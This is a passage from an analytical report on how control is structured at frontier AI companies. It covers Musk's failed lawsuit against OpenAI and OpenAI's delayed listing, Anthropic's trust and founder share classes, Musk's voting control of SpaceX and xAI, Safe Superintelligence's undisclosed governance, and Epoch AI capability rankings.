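Musk's lawsuit could have undone the restructuring. He sued Altman and OpenAI in August 2024, arguing that his donations and his dealings with the founders had created a charitable trust, and that they broke it by turning OpenAI into a business. He also claimed that Altman and Brockman had unjustly enriched themselves and that Microsoft had helped. He asked the court to unwind the for-profit structure and to direct $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust rather than to him.

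The trial in Oakland, California, included three weeks of testimony, much of it about the 2017 quarrel and Altman's dismissal in 2023. On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had missed a three-year deadline for suing (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because whether Musk sued in time is a question of fact, and plenty of evidence supported the jury's finding.

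OpenAI won, but nobody ruled on whether it had betrayed its charitable purpose. The jury in effect decided that Musk had grounds to sue before August 2021, and so had waited too long when he filed in August 2024. By August 2021 OpenAI had a capped-profit company and billions of dollars from Microsoft, but its nonprofit was still fully in charge. A donor who suspects that a charity is drifting from its purpose may therefore have to sue while the harm is still speculative, because by the time it is obvious, the deadline may have passed.

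Fortune reported that most legal analysts had expected Musk to lose. His own conduct in 2017 also made him a poor champion of the nonprofit. The result leaves enforcement mainly to the two attorneys general, who have agreed not to oppose the restructuring but can still act if OpenAI breaks its commitments. One commitment is to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) noted that the first report was due soon.

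### The postponed stock listing

After the trial, OpenAI applied in June 2026 to list its shares on the stock market. Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026) reported that Altman published a long post at the same time, arguing that AI should be broadly distributed and that a handful of companies or governments shouldn't control it.

If OpenAI went public, the Foundation's eight directors would still choose the company's board. That protects the mission from the stock market, but it also means that very few people would control decisions Altman wants to spread more widely. A listing would distribute OpenAI's shares more widely, and its products already reach hundreds of millions of people, but owning a few shares or using ChatGPT gives nobody a say in what OpenAI builds or whom it refuses to serve.

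OpenAI then delayed its listing. At the end of June, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion, compared with $852 billion that spring. In September, Altman told Fortune that OpenAI wouldn't rush. *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) discussed that interview alongside growing fears about AI safety. According to *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026), he called it an "ill-advised moment to go public", and the date moved to 2027. The valuation target and safety fears may both explain the delay, since such fears can also lower the price that investors will pay.

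Brockman was more upbeat that autumn. He said that OpenAI would go public when the time was right and that he had "never felt more confident", Ryan reported in *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*. Annualised revenue had risen by 70% in one quarter, mostly because of sales to businesses.

Once OpenAI is listed, far more shareholders will be able to sue over how its directors balance profit and mission. If the board has delayed a dangerous model, such a suit should be hard to win, because directors must ignore profit on safety questions. That rule will protect directors less if they turn down a profitable customer to avoid concentrating power, unless they can show that the decision was a matter of safety or security. A listing could also help the public, because OpenAI would normally have to disclose to investors the rights attached to its shares, which might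 finally reveal how much the Foundation's warrant is worth.

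## Anthropic's trust, founder share and stock listing

Seven people left OpenAI in 2020, the year after it took its first $1 billion from Microsoft, and founded Anthropic in 2021. They were Dario Amodei, now chief executive; his sister Daniela, now president and chair of the board; Tom Brown; Jack Clark; Jared Kaplan; Sam McCandlish; and Christopher Olah. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, they have at times acted differently from other AI companies to advance their own vision of AI safety. The documents for Anthropic's first investment round, in 2021, already provided for an outside committee that would eventually elect directors.

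Wanting to make AI safer doesn't by itself explain why Anthropic's founders started a company. They could have joined a university or a nonprofit and studied models that other people built.

### The case for building at the frontier

When Anthropic described its governance in detail in 2023, it argued that effective safety research depends on building frontier models, presumably because weaker models may never show the behaviour that researchers worry about. Those models are expensive, and customers help pay for them. A company with good models and a healthy business can also start what Anthropic calls a "race to the top", in which competitors adopt its safety measures to avoid looking worse.

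One reply is that Anthropic gave the other developers another rival to fear. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, three teams face a 67% chance of disaster when e = 1, µ = 1 and no team knows its own or any other team's capability. Adding a fourth team, even a well-intentioned one, raises that chance to 75%.

The founders could answer that the model gets one thing wrong. It assumes that each unit of safety costs a team one unit of speed. Call that cost k. If customers reward careful developers, or if safety research also makes models more useful, k falls below 1, a team gains less ground by cutting corners, and the teams' level of safety becomes:

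s = µ / (k × e × n)

With four teams and k = 0.75, the chance of disaster is back to 67%, and with k = 0.5 it is 50%. By this measure, Anthropic's arrival made the race safer only if it reduced the capability that teams give up for safety by more than a quarter, at its rivals as well as at Anthropic. Anthropic told investors in 2026 that it has a culture in which capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing". If so, k is very low at Anthropic, but that helps much less if k is still close to 1 at the other companies.

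thezvi, who went through Anthropic's 2026 prospectus closely, came away thinking that it played down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay real costs for safety. On this reading, Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails, and it won't slow down unless the whole industry does. That is a reasonable position for a company that expects the others to carry on without it. Every team in the race model could say the same.

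### The trust as Anthropic designed it

Anthropic based its case for unusual governance on externalities, the harms and benefits that a deal brings to people who took no part in it, such as the harm a factory's smoke does to its neighbours. Anthropic thought AI might create larger externalities than any earlier technology, including "fundamental threats to humanity", before laws had caught up. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can consider the public's interests, but only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them.

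In 2023 Anthropic replaced the planned committee with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it described as "a different kind of stockholder". Its five trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, and their backgrounds are supposed to cover AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

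The trust received the Class T shares, which let it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. The number of these directors would grow as time passed and the company raised more money, and had to reach a majority of the board within four years. Anthropic must also notify the trust of certain actions that could significantly change the company. Investors from that funding round onwards got one board seat of their own.

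Anthropic expected the trust to intervene only in extreme cases, not in ordinary business. For example, the company's leaders might care more about being first to market than about checking a new model for catastrophic risks or protecting it from foreign governments' spies. The trustees wouldn't decide what to do in such cases themselves, but they could choose directors who would.

Anthropic started the trust gradually because it thought a young company works best when few people have a say in running it, and because it wanted time to correct mistakes in what it called an experiment. It also allowed the trust to be changed so that it could correct such mistakes. The trustees could make most changes with the agreement of the board or the other stockholders, but a sufficiently large majority of stockholders could also change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent.

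Anthropic said that the majority of stockholder votes needed to rewrite the trust would rise as the trust gained power, but it didn't say how large that majority was. Suppose the trust's directors refuse to release a profitable model, and stockholders with 75% of the votes want it released. The stockholders could get their way by rewriting the trust if that took two-thirds of the votes, but not if it took 85%. The trust would elect a majority of the board in either case, so its ordinary powers don't show whether stockholders could overrule it.

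Critics complained that they couldn't look up the rule because Anthropic hadn't published the trust agreement. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, an early October LessWrong post, loops (2026) searched the company's certificate of incorporation instead. The certificate let nobody override the trust. It allowed the Class T share to become an ordinary share only if the trust and large majorities of several other classes consented. loops concluded that the way to dismantle the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was still private. The trust doesn't have to file anything publicly.

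### New trustees and an empty seat

Of the first five trustees, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, was still serving in October 2026. The four who had left were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that often advises the US government; Kanika Bahl of the development charity Evidence Action; Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures, which housed several effective altruist projects; and Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and was the only one of the five known for his work in technical AI safety.

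*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) listed three newer trustees. Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security, joined in October. The fifth seat was vacant.

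The four trustees are eminent, and the former central banker among them has experience making decisions that markets dislike. But none is known mainly for work on AI safety, and thezvi thought the trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees would have trouble judging for themselves whether a model was too dangerous to release. They would depend on the directors they had chosen, who would depend on what Anthropic's staff told them.

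The trust also had less control of the board than it appeared to have. According to loops, in early October it could fill four of the seven seats but had filled only three. Its directors were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. The other three were the two Amodeis, elected by the common stockholders, and Yasmin Razavi, chosen by the investors. If the board had split three to three, the chief executive would have had the deciding vote.

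The trustees could have fixed this by filling the seat. But the rule after the listing still refers to a majority of the board's authorised seats, so the trust's directors can again lack a majority whenever one of those seats is empty.

The trust also cannot dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* pointed out. It would have to persuade its directors to do it or replace them with people who would. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive directly in 2023, and he was back within days. Anthropic's trustees have less direct control than that board had, and to replace the chief executive they would need directors who had prepared the staff and lined up a successor.

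### Five classes of shares

The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* had reported by September 2026 that Anthropic planned to give its founders extra votes before it sold shares to the public. Its leaders had never had extra votes. The details appeared on 26 October in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before a listing. Investors could buy the shares on Nasdaq from 19 November.

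Anthropic now has five classes of stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and staff | One per share, 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None unless the law requires it | Same as Class A |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
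| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company that the seven founders own | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

(Anthropic's Class N has nothing to do with OpenAI's Class N shares, which control the choice of OpenAI's directors.)

The Class F share always has about 0.4% more votes than all the Class A shares combined, since 50.1 divided by 49.9 is roughly 1.004. If Anthropic issues another billion Class A shares, Class F gains just over a billion votes. Anthropic's founders can therefore keep selling stock to pay for computers without losing control, as founders of an ordinary company eventually would.

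Amazon and Google, which sell Anthropic computing and own part of it, hold non-voting Class N shares. If they could vote, they might gain the sort of influence that Microsoft had over OpenAI. When one of them sells Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally convert to Class A and regain their votes.

The change reduced investors' say in who sits on the board. In 2023 Anthropic had given them a board seat so that someone would represent them directly "into the future". Now the trust elects most directors, and the founders' share normally decides who gets the other seats. Popular AI (2026) noted in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the trust and the founders can therefore choose the entire board between them.

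Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust elects most of Anthropic's board. Controlled companies are exempt from some Nasdaq rules, including one that requires an independent committee to nominate directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, an executive, on its nominating committee. Although the trust exists to provide independent oversight, its power to elect most of the board allowed Anthropic to make that committee less independent.

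### How much the founders own

The founders own a small part of the company they control. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists each founder's holding before and after the offering, counting stock options and shares they will receive later. Each founder sold 3,378,378 shares and kept between 237 million and 241 million, or about 1.67 billion in total for the seven.

The total number of shares follows roughly from another figure. Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares into its Public Benefit Fund, and Lichtenberg gives that as about 5% of the company. So there are around 17 billion shares, and the founders own about 10% of them. Dario Amodei's part is about 1.4%. (A person close to the company had earlier put it at about 2%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.)

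Amodei's 237,259,602 shares were worth about $19.7 billion at the offer price of $83, before subtracting what he must pay to exercise his options. He sold shares for about $280 million.

Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. The table shows the effect this would have if they gave away 80% of the shares they held after the offering and other people voted the donated shares.

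| | After the listing | After giving away 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' share of the company | About 10% | About 2% |
| Value at $83 a share | $139 billion | $28 billion |
| Votes through the Class F share | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| Votes through their own Class A shares | About 11% | About 2% |

If the founders vote all their shares the same way, they therefore have about 61% of the general votes now and would have about 52% after keeping their pledge. Class F now gives them a share of the votes five times as large as their share of the company, and it would be 25 times as large once they kept the pledge.

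The pledge would give about $111 billion to good causes, nearly as much as the OpenAI Foundation's stake was worth at the restructuring. This is a serious response to the fear that AGI would make its builders extremely rich, although Amodei would still have almost $4 billion at the offer price. But the pledge applies only to the founders, and outside investors can keep everything they earn because Anthropic has no equivalent of OpenAI's old profit caps.

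The pledge also takes almost no power from the founders, because Class F lets them keep their influence when they give shares away. Without it, a founder who wanted to keep control would have had a reason to hold on to every share. Amodei has also kept the votes on 4.6 million Anthropic shares that he doesn't own. They are held by donor-advised funds, which are accounts from which donors recommend grants to charities.

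### Overruling the trust

The founders alone can't overrule the trust, but thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that they and the employees together can. Class E gives employees votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, and they can use these votes only on special matters. Someone who gives away 10,000 shares would normally lose 10,000 votes, but Class E appears to make up for that loss on those matters.

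In 2023, Anthropic described an override by stockholders in general, which at the time meant that outside investors might get rid of the trust if it was costing them money. An override that depends on the founders and their staff protects the trust better against investors but less well against the company's leaders, the people it is most important for the trust to be able to restrain.

If the trustees came to believe that the founders were rushing a dangerous model, they could replace their directors, and the new board could stop the release. But if most of the employees sided with the founders, the two groups could vote to take away the trust's power. OpenAI's staff and chief executive also defeated a board together, but they had to threaten to destroy the company to do it.

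Writing this into the rules has some merit. No board can run an AI company whose founders and staff all refuse to work for it, so the trust might have lost such a dispute anyway. A vote is less destructive than a walkout, and the founders have to win over employees, who could refuse. The weighting also favours employees who have given away much of their stock and so gain less from a higher share price. But these employees work for the executives who would be asking for their support, and many will have spent years on the model in question.

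### If the founders disagree or leave

Each founder has one vote in Founder LLC. On most questions, four founders form a majority and can decide how to use the Class F share. Together those four would own less than 6% of Anthropic. Some decisions need a larger majority, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which describes the final version of the prospectus.

If no majority of the founders agrees, the Class F votes generally divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, one founder might have left and the other six might split three to three over a shareholder proposal. If 60% of the Class A votes are cast for it, 60% of the Class F votes also count for it, and it passes. Public shareholders can therefore decide a question when the founders are evenly divided, though the founders also vote their own Class A shares, which make up more than a fifth of the class.

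The founders keep this power until the number of them in the LLC has stayed below three for 90 days. Anthropic takes back the share 450 days later without paying for it, so the whole process lasts about a year and a half. If exactly three founders were left, two would be a majority and could, in principle, direct just over half of the general votes in one of the world's most valuable companies.

The Class E shares expire at the same time as Class F. The trust keeps Class T, which has no expiry date, and ordinary shareholders elect the remaining directors. The trust would then be at its strongest, because it would still choose most of the board and the founders and employees could no longer use their special votes against it.

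Anthropic's board would then divide into three groups of similar size, with three-year terms, so in a normal year shareholders could replace only about a third of the directors whose seats they control. KSL notes that companies once used this arrangement to discourage hostile takeovers, and that large American companies have mostly abandoned it. It would matter most if the trust had also lost its Class T share, because while the trust held it, a buyer would face a board that the trust had largely chosen. Anthropic has planned for that loss too, and the directors would have to follow the provisions on its public benefit even if someone not committed to its mission obtained the share.

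### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic warned buyers of Class A shares that they generally wouldn't be able to affect any vote "regardless of how they vote", Lichtenberg reported. It said its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with the company's financial interests, even in the long term, and that it might delay or give up business opportunities for its mission. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relays a CNBC report, Anthropic also said that the trust and the founders may have different interests from other shareholders, and that their control could obstruct a takeover or an attempt to remove directors.

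These warnings partly serve the same purpose as the agreement that OpenAI's investors signed in 2019, in which they accepted that the Charter came before their returns. A shareholder who has read the warnings will find it hard to claim later that Anthropic hid its priorities. But the warnings don't put the mission first. Anthropic's directors must still balance it against profit, and investors have only been warned that the directors' decisions may go against them.

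Extra votes for founders are no longer unusual. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in America in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Founders may be able to demand these terms because their companies are already very promising, so the higher returns don't show that founder control makes companies better.

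### Seven people and a trust

Anthropic defends the arrangement by saying that its seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". If a listed company held back a model for six months, angry shareholders could normally replace the board, but Anthropic's shareholders can't. Nobody can buy the company against the founders' will either, which deals with the danger that a careful developer might have to sell itself to a careless one. No single founder has control. The Straits Times contrasts this with SpaceX, where Musk gained most of the power when the company listed, and points out that Anthropic's seven founders have stayed together for more than five years.

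Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* objects that seven is a worryingly small number, and that public shareholders have to take the founders' suitability on faith. The founders have also in effect chosen themselves. Benjamin Mann has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, and the company admits that people often call him a co-founder, but he isn't a member of Founder LLC and has no say in how it votes. The trustees might have been an outside check on the founders, but the board chose the first trustees, and the trustees now choose one another. No government, customer or member of the public appoints anyone in either group.

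The seven are a weaker check on one another than strangers would be. Two are brother and sister, all of them work at the company, and some have known each other for over a decade. This closeness may be why they trust each other with such an arrangement, but it also makes them more likely to all make the same mistake.

Protection from shareholders helps only if the shareholders are the ones pushing for recklessness. For years, Meta resisted activist shareholders who tried to raise children's safety at its annual meetings, and its founder has enough votes to ignore them. In August 2026, the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. Anthropic's founders can just as easily ignore outside investors who think the company is being careless.

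Voting control also doesn't free Anthropic from its financial commitments. The Wall Street Journal, which thezvi quotes, found that Anthropic has promised to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years, and that it can't cancel most of the contracts. That is $45 billion to $64 billion a year. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $67 billion a year at that rate, so it has to keep selling at close to its current pace just to pay for computing, whatever its shareholders think. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, enough to survive a long delay to one product. A pause of several years would be much harder, because Anthropic would still owe money to Amazon and Google, even though they have no votes.

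Anthropic's founders have avoided control by one man, the worst feature of Musk's 2017 plan for OpenAI. Sutskever and Brockman had wanted Musk to set a date for giving up control, but Anthropic's founders have not set one either. Their power lasts as long as three of them stay, which thezvi expects to be well past the point when Anthropic anticipates runaway progress in AI. In that case, the trust would gain full independence only after the founders had made the decisions Anthropic created the trust for.

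## xAI and Safe Superintelligence, two companies started by OpenAI founders

In 2017 Sutskever helped stop Musk from taking control of OpenAI. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. This time neither needed the other's agreement, so each could choose the structure he wanted.

### Musk's reasons for starting xAI

X.AI Corp. became a Nevada corporation on 9 March 2023, according to SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a record from the state's business portal. Later that month Musk signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4.

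In April 2023, Elon Musk told the television host Tucker Carlson that he wanted to create a third option besides Google and the partnership of Microsoft and OpenAI. He complained that OpenAI was teaching its systems to be politically correct instead of truthful. He also thought that an AI that cared above all about understanding the universe probably wouldn't wipe people out, because people are an interesting part of the universe.

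The argument for a third option repeats the argument for founding OpenAI, but adds OpenAI to the list of companies to fear. The theory about curiosity is weaker. Scientists find mice interesting and experiment on them, and a curious AI might want to keep only a few people to study. Even if the theory is right, it addresses only the risk of accidents, and a truthful system could still make its owner extremely powerful.

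### The benefit status and the mergers

xAI started as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a PBC. The Decoder quotes its purpose, which was to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". A bakery could adopt the same purpose, which mentions neither AI nor safety. The Decoder adds that Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess its public impact every year and to publish a report.

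xAI gave up this status on 9 May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for turning a charity into a business. (He withdrew that first lawsuit in June and filed the one that went to trial in August.) It did so quietly enough that Fortune (2025) still listed it as a public benefit corporation a year later, and so did xAI's own lawyers in a court case. The company hasn't explained the decision.

The change probably made little difference to how xAI made decisions, because only shareholders could have enforced the duty and Musk controlled the company. But the public lost its right to a yearly report. Benefit status offers little protection if the person it is supposed to restrain can drop it without anyone else's approval. OpenAI's company, by contrast, needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission.

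Musk then combined xAI with his other businesses. xAI bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter, on 28 March 2025, and his rocket company SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026. Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller in each deal. The dates come from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before listing its shares.

SpaceX now presents itself to investors largely as an AI company. It estimates its total addressable market at $28.5 trillion, of which $26.5 trillion, or 93%, is AI. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reported that SpaceX's revenue in 2025 was $18.67 billion, so the estimate is more an ambition than a forecast. Still, OpenAI's founders had feared that one company would capture wealth on this scale.

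### Musk's votes in SpaceX

SpaceX sold its shares at $135 each and expected trading to start on 12 June 2026 (SpaceX (2026)). The public bought Class A shares, which have one vote each. Class B shares have ten, and Musk holds almost 92% of them. After the offering he had 82.3% of all the votes. About a fifth of all the votes came from 1.3 billion shares that he can already vote but will keep only if he and the company meet certain conditions.

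The Class B holders, voting separately, elect and remove 51% of the directors, rounded up, which is five on a board of nine. All shareholders together elect the others, and Musk has most of those votes too. Only the Class B holders can remove him as a director, chairman or chief executive. In a letter reported by Fortune (2026), overseers of several investment funds objected that he can be fired only if he votes against himself.

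The Council of Institutional Investors (CII), which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, also objected. CII (2026) pointed out that Class B holders will choose most of the board as long as a single Class B share exists. Musk could therefore keep control of the board even if he sold nearly all his shares. A Class B share generally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it, so each sale shrinks the class. Other people own about 477 million Class B shares, and Musk needs only slightly more than that to outvote them.

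The table shows what would happen if all his shares had vested and he sold everything except 480 million Class B shares, while the other Class B holders kept theirs.

| | After the listing | After the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's share of the company | 46% | 3.6% |
| Value at $135 a share | $819 billion | $65 billion |
| His share of all votes | 82% | 22% |
| His share of Class B votes | 92% | 50.2% |
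| Directors he can choose | All | 51%, rounded up |

Anthropic's founders can also keep their votes while owning very little, but there are seven of them, and a separate trust elects most of the board.

SpaceX's other shareholders can't easily go to court instead. To sue on the company's behalf, they need 3% of its shares, worth about $53 billion at the offer price. Texas law allows this requirement, and SpaceX moved its legal home there from Delaware in 2024. Shareholders can combine their stakes, but few groups could reach that amount.

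Putting a proposal to a vote is just as hard. On most subjects, the proposers must have held 3% for at least six months and solicit shareholders who have 67% of the voting power. The shareholders other than Musk together have less than 18%, so nobody can meet the requirement without asking Musk for support. Texas passed the law behind this rule in 2025, and SpaceX expects someone to challenge it in court eventually.

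Musk also has some power over a competitor. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use about 325,000 chips. After the first three months, either company can cancel with 90 days' notice. SpaceX would lose $15 billion a year by cancelling, which gives it a strong reason not to, but the people making that decision wouldn't answer to Anthropic or the public.

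### His defence of founder control

In OpenAI's early days, Musk warned that if DeepMind won the race to AGI, one mind would be in charge of the world. In 2017 he said he would control OpenAI only at first, whereas his right to choose most of SpaceX's directors has no end date.

Musk's best-known argument for founder control was about Tesla, his car company. Fortune (2026) noted that SpaceX's share structure resembles one he had suggested for Tesla. In January 2024 he wrote that he was uncomfortable turning Tesla into a leader in AI and robotics unless he had about 25% of the votes. He wanted enough to be influential, but not so much that other shareholders couldn't overrule him. In October 2025 he told Tesla's investors that he didn't want to build a "robot army" and then lose his job because firms that advise shareholders had recommended voting against him.

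This worry is reasonable, because a founder who takes the dangers seriously can't do much about them if shareholders can replace him with someone who doesn't. Shareholders who own a company through index funds may never have thought about AGI. But by Musk's own standard, he has far too many votes in SpaceX, because the other shareholders there can't overrule him.

SpaceX adds that Musk's large stake gives him an economic incentive to help the company succeed. That should reassure investors who worry that he will neglect their investment, but it is less reassuring to people who fear a race to AGI, because the reward for winning is one reason to cut corners on safety.

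Founder control also raises the question of who succeeds the founder. According to Altman, Musk once suggested leaving control of OpenAI to his children. At SpaceX, Class B shares can keep their ten votes each after certain transfers within a family, so an heir might inherit much of Musk's power. The company admits that it depends heavily on Musk, who also runs Tesla and several other businesses, and that replacing him could be slow and difficult.

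### Sutskever's company without products

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, six months after he helped dismiss Altman. In June he announced Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross, an investor and entrepreneur, and Daniel Levy, who had also worked at OpenAI. They wrote in their founding statement that the company had "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". They also wrote that its business model would insulate safety, security and progress from "short-term commercial pressures", and that they would have no product cycles to distract them.

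A company that sells a chatbot has to match its rivals' new versions or lose customers. Its researchers spend much of their time on the next release, and computers that could run safety experiments are used to answer customers' questions instead. Sutskever's team at OpenAI had fewer resources for studying the risks of advanced AI after ChatGPT became a success, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report. A company with no customers can spend another six months on testing without losing sales.

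But the founders promised protection only from short-term pressure. Their investors still expect to make money eventually, and the company has only one product to earn it from. The pressure to release will therefore be strongest when the superintelligence seems ready, which is also when a mistake would do the most harm. Hetzner (2024) noted at the time that the founders hadn't said how they would pay their bills and earn a return, or whether they would cap investors' profits as OpenAI did.

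Having no products also doesn't remove the fear that a rival will build AGI first. OpenAI had no products in 2016, when Musk was demanding urgency because of DeepMind. Sutskever and his co-founders wrote that they would "advance capabilities as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. That is a good rule if they can tell when safety has fallen behind, but outsiders can't check this. Safe Superintelligence had published no research by August 2026.

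Sutskever had defended this kind of secrecy at OpenAI in 2016. It keeps careless competitors from copying the work, but it also prevents outsiders from finding flaws the developers missed, as users and independent researchers regularly do with released models. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said he had come to place more importance on people encountering powerful AI gradually and ahead of time.

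### Investors, suppliers and a possible first model

JNS reported that Safe Superintelligence had a funding round of about $2 billion in early 2025 at a valuation of $30 billion, six times its valuation the previous September. The company had about 20 employees.

That spring Meta tried to buy Safe Superintelligence, but Sutskever refused. Meta instead hired Gross, who left the company at the end of June 2025. Sutskever then became chief executive and Levy president. Selling would have put the company under a larger one's control, as happened to DeepMind, so the refusal counts in Sutskever's favour. But it isn't clear whether he could have refused on his own or needed his investors' agreement.

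Nvidia, the chipmaker, also invested in July 2026. According to Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026), Safe Superintelligence expected the deal to increase its computing power tenfold within a year. The companies didn't disclose the amount. Webrazzi's *Nvidia, Ilya Sutskever’ın yapay zeka girişimi Safe Superintelligence’a 5 milyar dolar yatırım* (2026) put it at $5 billion, and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put the company's total funding at $7 billion. Nvidia's $5 billion and the $2 billion round would account for that entire total, leaving nothing from earlier investors, so at least one of these figures is probably approximate.

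Nvidia agreed to invest only after getting "rare access" to the secret research, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026). Google's parent, Alphabet, had already invested, and Safe Superintelligence had been using Google's chips. Sutskever, who once feared that DeepMind's leader might create an AGI dictatorship, has therefore relied on DeepMind's owner for money and chips. Having two rival suppliers makes him less dependent on either than OpenAI was on Microsoft in 2023. But training on ten times as much computing power is expensive, and because the company has no sales, he will have to keep persuading investors to pay for it. Those investors could press him for results much as customers would.

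Safe Superintelligence may soon have customers too. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (机器之心, 2026) reported that the investor Gavin Baker had said on a podcast that the company planned to release its first model in August 2026. In late August, Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, one of the company's backers, said he had access to the year's most important new model but did not name it. The company had not released a model by early October. If it sells one before it has built superintelligence, it will give up the main safeguard it advertised in 2024.

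### Who could overrule them

Musk's control of SpaceX is on the public record, but much less is known about who controls Safe Superintelligence. Its founders described it only as an American company with offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. They haven't published a charter, a list of directors or the voting rights of its shares. The "Inc." in its name means it is a corporation, but it could still be a public benefit corporation, since some of those use "Inc." too. Its investors may have board seats or a veto over a sale, as start-up investors often do.

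Neither company has disclosed an outside body that can overrule its leaders on safety or the use of AGI, a power that OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's trust have in principle. Under SpaceX's voting rules, creating one would require Musk's agreement. Governments and courts can still intervene in both companies. Safe Superintelligence could also have a secret agreement, as DeepMind did with Google, but a secret safeguard does little to reassure anyone.

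If Musk decided that a new model was too dangerous, he could hold it back for years and no shareholder could stop him. Sutskever could also wait, at least until his money ran out. This is an advantage over an ordinary company whose board wants higher sales, but only if the man in charge recognises the danger. In 2017 Sutskever wasn't willing to rely on Musk to do that and wanted a deadline for spreading power out, though he hasn't announced one for his own company.

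## How concentrated advanced AI has become

DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence all had founders who feared that too few people would control AGI, and by starting companies they added competitors to the field. But very few people may still control a field with many competing companies, and governments may or may not be able to overrule them.

### How many companies are near the front

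The research institute Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the top score for 352 days from March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus beat it in February 2024. That was the first of 17 changes at the top up to June 2026, and the median leader held the top score for about seven weeks.

These are changes of model, though, and the new leader often came from the same company as the old one. In December 2024 OpenAI's o1 replaced its o1-mini in first place, and the two together led for more than six months. A series of OpenAI releases also held the top score from 11 December 2025 until Epoch's count ended. Globaia, a website that draws on Epoch's data, counts 12 changes from one company to another since GPT-4.

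Epoch also counts any higher score as a new lead, however small. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 0.3 points, far less than the margin of error.

The table shows five American developers' best scores in Epoch's June data and the computing power each used in December 2025, measured as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. The computing power figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

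| Developer | Best score, June 2026 | Chips in use, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 161.3 | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Anthropic | 161.0 | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Google DeepMind | 155.1 | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Meta | 154.6 | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI | 148.9 | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

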